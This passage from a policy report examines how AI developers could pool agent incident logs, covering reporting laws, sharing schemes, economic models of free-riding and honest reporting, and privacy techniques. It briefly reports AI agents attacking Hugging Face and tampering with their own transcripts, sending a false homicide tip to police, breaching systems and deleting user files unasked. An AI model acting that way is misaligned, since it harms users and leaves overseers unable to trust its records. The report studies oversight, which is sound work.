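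He also points out that the organisations an agent acts on have their own logs, which the agent didn't write. These could help check a developer's account, particularly since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tampered with their transcripts.

### What the law requires

Three legal regimes require AI developers to report incidents, or soon will, but they are mostly concerned with very severe events.

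California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
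- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

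California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. A coding agent wiping a user's entire drive would fall much further below it.

Other developers don't receive the reports, which the law exempts from public-records requests. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The summary could alert developers to a new type of incident, but it won't let them match incidents to the system responsible.

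New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's definitions, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office within the state's financial regulator.

The European Union's AI Act covers a broader range of incidents. Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. An agent's destruction of a company's main database might qualify, but its deletion of a single folder probably wouldn't. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

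OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. But GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent external investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

A regulator with reports from several companies could still notice a common cause and warn everyone, as NHTSA did when driverless cars kept obstructing emergency workers. But these laws don't require developers to report how many tasks their agents performed without harm, so a regulator can't use the reports to calculate how often any particular action causes harm.

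Short reporting deadlines also don't help much if a developer takes months to notice an incident. An Anthropic model sent its false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic took 72 days to detect it, according to the TechRadar article. The article also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a system there. A count of incidents at the end of August would have missed the false tip even if Anthropic had been required to report it within 24 hours of discovery.

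### What anyone can read or report

OpenAI discloses more than these laws require. After the Hugging Face attack, it published a technical report and gave outside investigators access to transcripts. GovAI describes such investigations as limited and voluntary.

OpenAI's routine safety documents sometimes include a denominator, as with the forecast rate of harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes them more useful in that respect than its incident reports. But these figures mostly measure how often a model does something, not how often it causes harm, so they would help Developer A work out how often a rival's agent deletes files without asking, but not how many users lose files.

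Users and independent researchers can report problems through FLARE-AI, which launched as a demonstration in July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a form with six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. The form accepts every kind of flaw or incident and prepares one report for all the affected developers, security bodies and public databases, including the AI Incident Database and AVID. So far, only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports directly.

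Sending one report to several developers is useful because an attack on one system often works on others. A researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations might now spend a day or more filling in their separate forms. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the systems collected different information and classified harms in incompatible ways, which makes the reports difficult to combine.

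A common form would solve that problem, but it would not supply the missing denominator, which only the company running the agent has.

### How the schemes compare

The table covers arrangements that exist or have a published draft. "No" means a scheme's main public descriptions don't call for the item.

| Scheme | Contributors | Recipients | Content | Near misses | Exposure | Propensities | Permitted uses | Legal force |
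|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member firms | The same firms | Flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Not a category | No | No | Nine safety and security uses | Voluntary |
| SAFE | Organisations that join | SAFE, affected organisations, sometimes the public | Security incidents involving agents | Some | No | No | Analysis and shared security guidance | Draft, voluntary |
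| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Mainly companies training or testing agents | Affected parties, NIST, NSA, sometimes the public | Unsanctioned actions and their causes | Yes | No | No, but preserved models could supply them | Not specified | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's own disclosures | OpenAI | Mostly the public | Incident reports and safety test results | At OpenAI's discretion | Sometimes | Sometimes, but only as average rates | Anyone can read them | Mostly voluntary |
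| FLARE-AI and public databases | Anyone | Developers, security bodies, the public | Flaws and incidents | Yes | No | No | Not specified | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | State government | Critical safety incidents | No, except some deception | No | No | State oversight | Mandatory |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State government | Much as in California | Much as in California | No | No | State oversight | Mandatory from January 2027 |
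| EU AI Act | Providers of the most advanced models | EU and national authorities | Serious incidents and corrective measures | No | No | No | Regulatory oversight | Mandatory |

Developer A couldn't estimate its loss rate from any row of this table. SAFE's records would be the most detailed, but they cover security incidents, so they would leave out most lost folders. Even to estimate the rate of break-ins, SAFE would need a count of the tasks in which an agent could have broken into something, or a random sample of those tasks.

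In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Joseph Hoefer (2026) argues more optimistically that a growing body of reports could reveal which failures recur and which safeguards catch them, and give insurers a better idea of which controls reduce risk. Reports alone can show that a failure recurs, but to find out whether a safeguard reduces risk, an insurer would also need to know how often companies used it when nothing went wrong.

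Incident reports are still useful for building tests. A developer could recreate another company's incident and see whether its own agent made the same mistake. That would help it find a dangerous behaviour, but the developer would still have to estimate how often customers would encounter the situation and what harm would follow.

### Rules still under construction

In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 visa applications on a live government website, the White House's AI task force told companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Companies that failed to comply could face unspecified consequences, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات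 الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned the defence official Emil Michael to design a reporting process. The meeting also began a 120-day period for the task force's work, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period would end in mid-February 2027. By 12 November, Michael was describing progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

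On 3 December, the White House and six companies agreed that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls by the end of January. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives no date for incident reporting. It is also unclear whether companies will see each other's reports or have to report exposure.

In the longer term, NIST plans to examine what AI system logs should contain and how organisations should share technical evidence, which could make logs easier to combine. MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines for this work. Participants at NIST's May workshop wanted common formats for recording and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

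Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the model for the planned body is FINRA, the industry organisation that regulates US brokers. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

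The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives more details of that report. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 writes that the body would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and would accredit independent auditors. Meta and many developers of open models weren't expected to join the first round of assessments.

This combination could help with pooling. If the reporting rules required each company to count its agents' tasks the same way, accredited auditors could check the counts without giving competitors access to the logs. Nothing public indicates that the founders plan to do this.

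### How much should developers have to report?

GovAI wants governments to require more reporting. It points out that several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, yet the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers themselves and companies that agents had breached. In its view, serious failures can currently happen without anyone having to report them or tell other developers what investigators learned.

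In a September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious events. Governments would specify which data developers must preserve, require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator, and make sure companies fix failures and share the lessons. GovAI also proposes testing legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

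The Frontier Model Forum favours narrow legal reporting duties, with separate voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. It argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials could overlook the important ones, while vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a duty to report to the government. The Forum adds that reports could be unreliable if deadlines are set on the assumption that a company has already found the cause.

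The Forum's members have an interest in keeping any new duties narrow, because they would have to comply with them. But Gailmard and colleagues, whose work on reporting systems appeared earlier, independently recommend a similar division.

Events in the summer of 2026 are evidence against relying on voluntary channels alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all belonged to the Forum's sharing agreement for more than a year, yet OpenAI's public announcement, rather than the agreement, led Anthropic to search its records. But the Forum's members can't share what they haven't noticed, and a legal duty to report near misses would have had the same weakness unless it also required companies to look for them.

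A third proposal ties reporting to a developer's own safety claims. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to make a documented case, before releasing a system, that it doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if a developer had claimed that its agent could not reach the internet during tests, an open connection would be reportable even if the agent never used it.

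Apollo Research argues that this definition would avoid both missed threats and unnecessary alarms. The definition would also make pooling harder, because two companies with different safety claims could have the same events but report different ones.

For an analyst, the wording of a reporting duty matters more than its breadth. Suppose two developers' agents each wrongly delete 1,000 folders a year, and backups restore all but 10. If the law requires reports of "significant near misses" without defining the term, one developer might report 80% of the restored folders and the other 20%. The first would appear to have four times as many near misses as the second, although their agents behaved identically.

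A rule that covered only permanent losses would produce 10 reports from each developer. That count would be accurate but imprecise, because the 95% interval for a count of 10 runs from about 5 to 18. The law could instead require developers to report how many folders an agent deleted and the user restored from a backup within 30 days. Each developer would then report about 990, and software could do most of the counting. American mines already report certain near misses under similarly specific rules.

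Neither GovAI's recommendations nor the Forum's brief explicitly calls for developers to report how many tasks went well. For Developer A, this is a bigger gap than the missing data on near misses. Its agent's 1,000 wrong deletions would be an error rate of 5% if the agent made 20,000 unrequested deletions, but only 0.05% if it made 2 million.

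## What keeps developers from sharing complete and truthful logs?

Even if a scheme's organizers request every record that Developer A needs, other developers may not supply them. To learn what happens when an agent deletes without asking, some developer has to let its agent do so and then share the results, including those that make the developer look careless. Companies have reasons to avoid both steps. Most of what we know about those reasons comes from economic models, whose assumptions may not hold for AI developers.

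### Waiting for someone else to take the risk

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, studied people who can learn from each other's trials of an uncertain option. Everyone can use the result of a trial, but the person who runs it bears the whole burden, so each person is tempted to wait for the others, which economists call free-riding. However, the prospect of learning from other people's later trials also encourages people to run their own sooner.

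Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analysed a simpler version that shows how much free-riding can cost. Suppose five developers could replace the safeguard on their cleanup agents with a new one, which is either twice as valuable as the old one or worthless. If it works, it will eventually catch a mistake in a way that proves it. The longer it goes without doing so, the more pessimistic the developers become. A team of N developers should go back to the old safeguard when the probability that the new one works falls to:

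cut-off = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

Here s is the value of the old safeguard, g is the value of the new one if it works, and μ is the developers' discount rate divided by the rate at which a working safeguard is shown to work. With s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, a single developer gives up on the new safeguard when the probability that it works falls to 1/3, while a team of five gives up at 1/7.

Suppose every developer starts out thinking a new safeguard has a 50% chance of working, and a working safeguard takes a year of use on average to produce a success that confirms it works. A developer on its own would try the safeguard for about eight months before giving up. A team of five would try it for almost 22 months in total, because all five would benefit from a success. But if the five see each other's results, decide separately and all follow the same strategy, they would try it for no more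 than about eight months in total. They would abandon a working safeguard half the time, compared with one time in six for the team.

Developers can do better by taking turns testing. Keller and colleagues found that players who swap roles often enough, in smaller and smaller steps, can do nearly the ideal amount of testing, though more slowly than a team would. An agreed schedule could have a similar effect.

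*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies learning from failures, which is closer to the problem of lost files. One of its examples is Airbus, which went back to an older type of battery for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries became the suspected cause of fires on Boeing's 787. In the paper's model, the presence of other users always makes people willing to try a technology at odds they would not accept alone, but free-riding is still the stronger effect. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021), however, finds that shared knowledge can substantially reduce free-riding when it leads to better innovations later.

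Information from outside the group can make free-riding worse. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), players test less themselves when more background information is available. A government programme that tested AI agents might therefore replace some of the developers' own tests.

In these models, the players who run the trials also bear the losses when trials fail. But when an AI developer tries letting its agent delete files without asking, its users lose the files if the agent makes a mistake. If the developer bears only part of that loss, it may run too many trials instead of too few.

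Pooling can also reduce harm to users by letting each developer test less. If five developers each collected outcomes from 2,000 deletions that users had not requested, at a 2% loss rate, about 200 users would lose files. If each collected 400 and shared them, all five would still have 2,000 outcomes to use, and about 40 users would lose files. Free-riding is a problem only if the total falls below what a safe decision requires, so developers could agree on a total in advance and divide the testing among themselves.

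Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, asked when an organiser should publish what early users of a technology discover. They found that the organiser does best by publishing bad news immediately and holding good news until a fixed date. Bad news stops people from adopting a bad technology, while the prospect of early good news mainly gives them a reason to wait. They assume that people can't reverse their decision to adopt, that they don't compete, and that a single piece of evidence settles whether the technology is good.

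For AI agents, the case for reporting incidents promptly seems stronger than the case for delaying good news. Delaying good news is meant to speed up adoption, which may be undesirable when users bear the risk. Until the fixed date, analysts would also have incident reports but no count of uneventful requests.

### When sharing strengthens a competitor

A company may gain from its rivals' data but lose customers to a rival that gains more. The same concern applies to sharing security information. The US government has encouraged industries to set up organisations for sharing information about cyber threats, and *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) examines why firms might or might not take part.

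*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) models two firms that use data to reduce their costs, with each extra record helping less than the one before. The firms share everything if both expect higher profits, and otherwise share nothing. The smaller firm always wants to share, but the larger one may refuse because it would learn little while its rival became much stronger.

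In the version where firms compete on how much they produce, and for the easiest learning tasks, the larger firm will share only if it has less than √(2/γ) times as much data as the smaller one. Here γ measures how similar their products are. A γ of 0 means the products don't compete, and a value close to 1 means they are nearly interchangeable.

| Similarity of products (γ) | Largest difference in data at which both firms share |
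|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times |

If firms compete on price instead, which is fiercer, the limit at γ = 0.8 falls to 1.3 times. Harder learning tasks raise the limits because extra data stays useful for longer.

Firms can reach a deal in more cases if they can share part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the firm with less data shares all of it, while the firm with more shares an amount that depends on the gap between them. At γ = 0.8, a firm with three times as much data as its rival would share only about 5% of its own data.

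The model assumes that both firms' data come from the same source, that each firm knows how much the other has, and that no legal restrictions apply. The first assumption removes one of the main reasons to pool logs, which is that different agents take different actions. Developer B has 20 times as many unasked deletions as Developer A. If those are the relevant data, B would refuse to exchange them in full. A could offer its records of asking first in return, since it has slightly more of them than B, but the model doesn't cover exchanges of different kinds of data.

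*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proposes contracts under which every firm gains equally from sharing, so that none falls behind. One of these contracts is both Pareto-optimal (no other arrangement would make one firm better off without making another worse off) and strategyproof (a firm can't gain by misrepresenting itself). The contracts concern data that improves products, so to apply them to incident logs, someone would first have to work out how much an accurate estimate of harm is worth to each developer.

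Safety records may be easier to share than ordinary training data because a serious accident at one company can make customers distrust the whole industry, so a developer would benefit when a competitor's agent became safer. But a developer with an unusually good safety record might want to keep that advantage, and competitors could learn from its logs how to match it.

### Making false reports costly

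A company can join a pool and still send misleading data. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models firms that each send the average of their own sample to a central server. Each firm wants its own final estimate to be accurate and its rivals' to be inaccurate.

A firm in this model can distort its report and then remove the distortion from the combined result it receives, which makes everyone else's estimates worse without harming its own. As long as the other firms give its report any weight, the firm gains by distorting the report further. The model therefore has no stable outcome in which all the distortions stay limited. Hiding a random part of the data has the same effect as adding a moderate amount of random noise, so a firm can mislead its rivals without inventing anything.

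One proposed remedy is to charge each developer a penalty rate times the squared distance between its report and the group's average, then share the money among the other developers. Suppose four developers report a loss rate of 2% and a fifth reports 0.5%. The average is 1.7%, so the squared distance is 0.09 for each of the four and 1.44 for the fifth. The fifth pays a net 1.35 times the penalty rate, and each of the others receives a net of about 0.34 times the rate. With five developers, honesty is a stable outcome if the penalty rate is above 1/15 of the value they place on a unit of squared error. The method needs at least three developers, because two reports are always equally far from their average.

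The researchers also tested the penalty in simulations where small groups of firms trained a shared model on handwriting or tweets. When the penalty was large enough, firms did best by adding almost no noise.

If firms can't exchange payments, the server can send a less accurate version of the combined estimate to firms whose reports look suspicious. In earlier versions of the paper, the researchers missed a weakness in this approach. A firm that ignores the combined estimate loses nothing when the server makes it less accurate, so the firm can distort its report without limit. The researchers found the error while using a language model to try to convert their proofs into a form a computer could check. Their corrected result requires every firm to rely at least a little on the combined estimate.

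This kind of penalty would be risky for incident data. The fifth developer might report 0.5% because its agent really is safer, and it would be penalized as much as if it had lied. The model allows firms to differ by chance, but it assumes that they all want to estimate the same overall average and that none knows beforehand that its rate is unusual.

Developers could also all understate their losses. If all five hid half their losses, each would report 1% and nobody would pay. The researchers acknowledge that stable outcomes with dishonest reporting exist but argue that firms would struggle to coordinate on one. But every developer has the same reason to underreport incidents, so they may not need to coordinate.

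An audit avoids both problems because it compares a developer's report with outside evidence instead of with other reports. Suppose Developer B left out 20 of its 40 losses. An auditor who contacted 500 of the 2,000 affected users at random and got replies from all of them would have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one missing loss. With 100 users, the chance would be 64%.

A pool also has to discourage companies from using others' data without contributing their own. Dorner and colleagues note that methods against free-riding often make the accuracy of what a participant receives depend on what it contributed. A pool of AI logs should judge contributions by how complete they are, because rewarding precision creates an incentive for risky behaviour.

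### Candid reports as evidence

Hoefer points out that the details that make an incident report useful for prevention also make it useful in court. A candid report may show what failed and which safeguards were inadequate, and a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use it to establish what the company and its engineers knew and when.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses value if participants fear legal liability, penalties or a competitive disadvantage. Uncertainty about what companies may share can have the same effect. The Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect its members' intellectual property and keep their exchanges within antitrust law, but these arrangements cover a narrow range of information.

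The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange has no formal safe harbour (legal protection for companies that make voluntary disclosures). Members would have to report an incident even if their staff believed the agent was in a simulation. A member would then have to document what it regarded as an honest mistake, and others might later use that document against it. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", and the alliance expects AI developers to adopt the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat information. This is weak evidence that companies would report fully, because supporting a draft is much easier than filing a damaging report.

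Developers can also be penalized for withholding information, as Cruise was for incomplete crash reports. But the risk of penalties gives a developer a reason to be candid only when it has a duty to report. Developers mostly have no duty to report logs of uneventful requests, which analysts need just as much as incident reports.

A narrow safe harbour might bar people from using a company's report as evidence but leave them free to seek the same facts from its original logs. Users who lost files could still make a claim. Protecting the company from all liability would encourage more reports but weaken its incentive to prevent harm. The safe harbour could apply only if the company keeps its original logs, so that an investigator could check the report against them.

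### Does safety cooperation need an antitrust exemption?

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and in September 2026 the leading AI companies disagreed publicly about whether it was an obstacle to working together. According to the Greek technology news site Infocom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the US government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the companies didn't need one for the work that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been doing together for several weeks.

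Amodei and Lehane may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Amodei had called for the industry to slow the development of its most powerful models, while Lehane compared the companies' work to safety cooperation between airlines. According to Infocom, lawyers have warned that coordination between the big AI companies could count as restricting output. Sharing incident records is closer to the airlines' safety cooperation than to an agreement to slow down, so the legal risk is probably lower.

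Sharing complete logs may pose some risk to competition, because analysts need the number of requests each agent handled as a denominator, and that number is a business secret. If Developer A tells Developer B how many requests its agent handled last month in each type of account, B learns how much A is selling and to whom. Competitors could use such figures to coordinate their prices or divide up customers. An independent body could reduce the risk by collecting the counts and publishing only combined rates, preferably some months later.

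Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 15 September that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill. The article described the odds of Congress passing any of the AI proposals before the end of the year as slim.

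Even if the exemption became law, it might not cover ordinary file loss, because an agent that misjudges which folders a user needs is probably not out of control. A pool that relied on the exemption could therefore collect the severe incidents but few of the records needed for comparison.

Another argument against exemptions is that they could reduce competition. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, has said that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. A pool that improved its members' products and excluded smaller companies would have a similar effect. Opening the pool to any developer that meets the same recording standards would address much of this objection and bring in more varied logs.

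### Sending totals instead of logs

Developers also have to protect their customers' privacy and their own trade secrets. The simplest arrangement is a trusted third party that receives full logs and publishes only combined results, as MITRE does for airlines. The third party can audit records, apply the same definitions to everyone, and test each company's agent on the other companies' requests without showing those requests to a competitor. But a single break-in or court order could expose every member's data.

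With federated estimation, described earlier, each developer keeps its logs and sends only totals. Individual conversations stay private, but the coordinator still learns each developer's loss rate.

Secure aggregation can hide those totals as well. Suppose Developers A, B and C have recorded 2, 40 and 8 losses. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts:

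- A and B agree on 517, A and C on 230, and B and C on 901.
- A sends 2 + 517 + 230 = 749.
- B sends 40 − 517 + 901 = 424.
- C sends 8 − 230 − 901 = −1,123.

The coordinator adds the three messages and gets 50, the true total. In a real system, the random numbers are large enough that a single message reveals nothing useful about the count behind it. The method can't hide the counts of only two developers from each other, because each can subtract its own count from the total to find the other's. A and B could also calculate C's count if they shared their own counts with each other.

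Secure aggregation also makes mistakes and lies harder to find. If B had recorded only a quarter of its losses, the coordinator would see a total of 20 instead of 50 and couldn't tell which company was responsible. The penalty that Dorner and colleagues propose requires each company's report. So does partial pooling, because it depends on how much the companies' rates differ. Developers may therefore have to let an auditor see more than the coordinator does.

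### The cost of privacy for rare incidents

Even a total can reveal something about one person. If a pool reports 42 losses on Monday and 43 on Tuesday, someone who knows that only one customer joined in between can tell that this customer lost files. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to published results. It guarantees that, for any possible result:

probability with a person's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

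The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, including someone's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, so a reader learns little about whether the record was included.

The amount of noise depends on ε and on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record could change the result. If each person contributes at most one incident to a count, the sensitivity is 1. The usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2 × sensitivity / ε, which is 1.4 incidents for this count at ε = 1.

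If the true count is 200, noise of this size hardly matters, because it raises the standard deviation only from about 14, due to chance alone, to 14.2. If the true count is 2, the noise has the same standard deviation as the chance variation, so adding it reduces precision as much as discarding half the data would. The published count would also be zero or less about 7% of the time.

The noise that differential privacy adds to published counts is most serious for a single severe incident. Suppose one user in the pool has had an entire drive erased, and readers take any published count above 0.5 to mean that this has happened. They would miss the incident 30% of the time, and they would get a false alarm equally often if no drive had been erased. Better software can't fix this, because differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one record is present, which is what other developers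 need to know.

A pool could publish severe incidents individually, with the user's consent or after an investigator had removed identifying details, and report common losses as totals with random noise added. Request counts are so large that noise barely affects their usefulness, since 10,000 requests plus or minus a few is as useful as the exact figure. Protecting users' privacy is therefore a poor reason to withhold these counts, although the noise would not hide how much business a company does.

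Importance weighting increases the noise added for privacy because a rare action can have a large weight. In Developer A's log, one lost folder adds 100 to the weighted sum, so the sensitivity is 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 141. Dividing by 10,000 requests gives 1.4 percentage points, which is as large as the estimate's standard error. In the balanced pool with Developer B, each loss has a weight of only 9.5 and there are 20,000 requests, so the noise falls to 0.07 points, compared with a standard error of 0.31. Pooling with a developer whose agent takes the action more often therefore reduces both the privacy noise and the standard error.

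These figures apply when each user appears once and the pool publishes one result. The pool would need ten times as much noise to protect a user who could have had ten incidents. If analysts asked 12 questions about the same records and split the ε of 1 equally among the questions, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 17.

Differential privacy is also a poor way to protect a company's trade secrets. To hide whether B had contributed its 40 losses, a pool would need noise with a standard deviation of about 57, which is more than A and B's combined total of 42 losses. Noise can also make an honest report look manipulated. Dorner and colleagues observe that the distortions in their model can also be read as a privacy defence, so penalizing unusual reports would penalize developers who were only protecting their users. A pool can avoid this by adding the noise once,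 after combining the reports.

### What redaction removes

Developers can also delete names, file paths and messages from individual records before sharing them, but this can remove the information that explains the agent's choice.

In the earlier example with build output and other folders, an analyst who didn't know the folder type got a loss rate of 0.56% instead of 2%. Removing folder names can cause the same error even if the analyst estimates the propensities by replaying the redacted requests, because the agent can no longer tell the two kinds of folder apart and might delete about 1% of each in the replays.

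The developer can avoid much of this error by working out the important details before it redacts anything. It can calculate the propensity from the full request, label the folder as build output, note whether a backup existed, and share those fields without the conversation. Other companies could then use the record without learning what the user was working on.

An exact propensity such as 0.0187 might also help a competitor identify a particular version of the agent. Rounding it to 0.02 would reduce the weight from about 53 to 50, a small error. But rounding 0.001 to two decimal places would give zero, and the analyst could not calculate a weight. Rounding to one or two significant figures is therefore safer than rounding to a fixed number of decimal places.

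Labels chosen in advance can't cover problems that developers discover later, such as agents deleting backups. If developers keep their original logs for an agreed period, the pool's operators can ask them to search the logs again and send a new label, without anyone else having to read the users' files.
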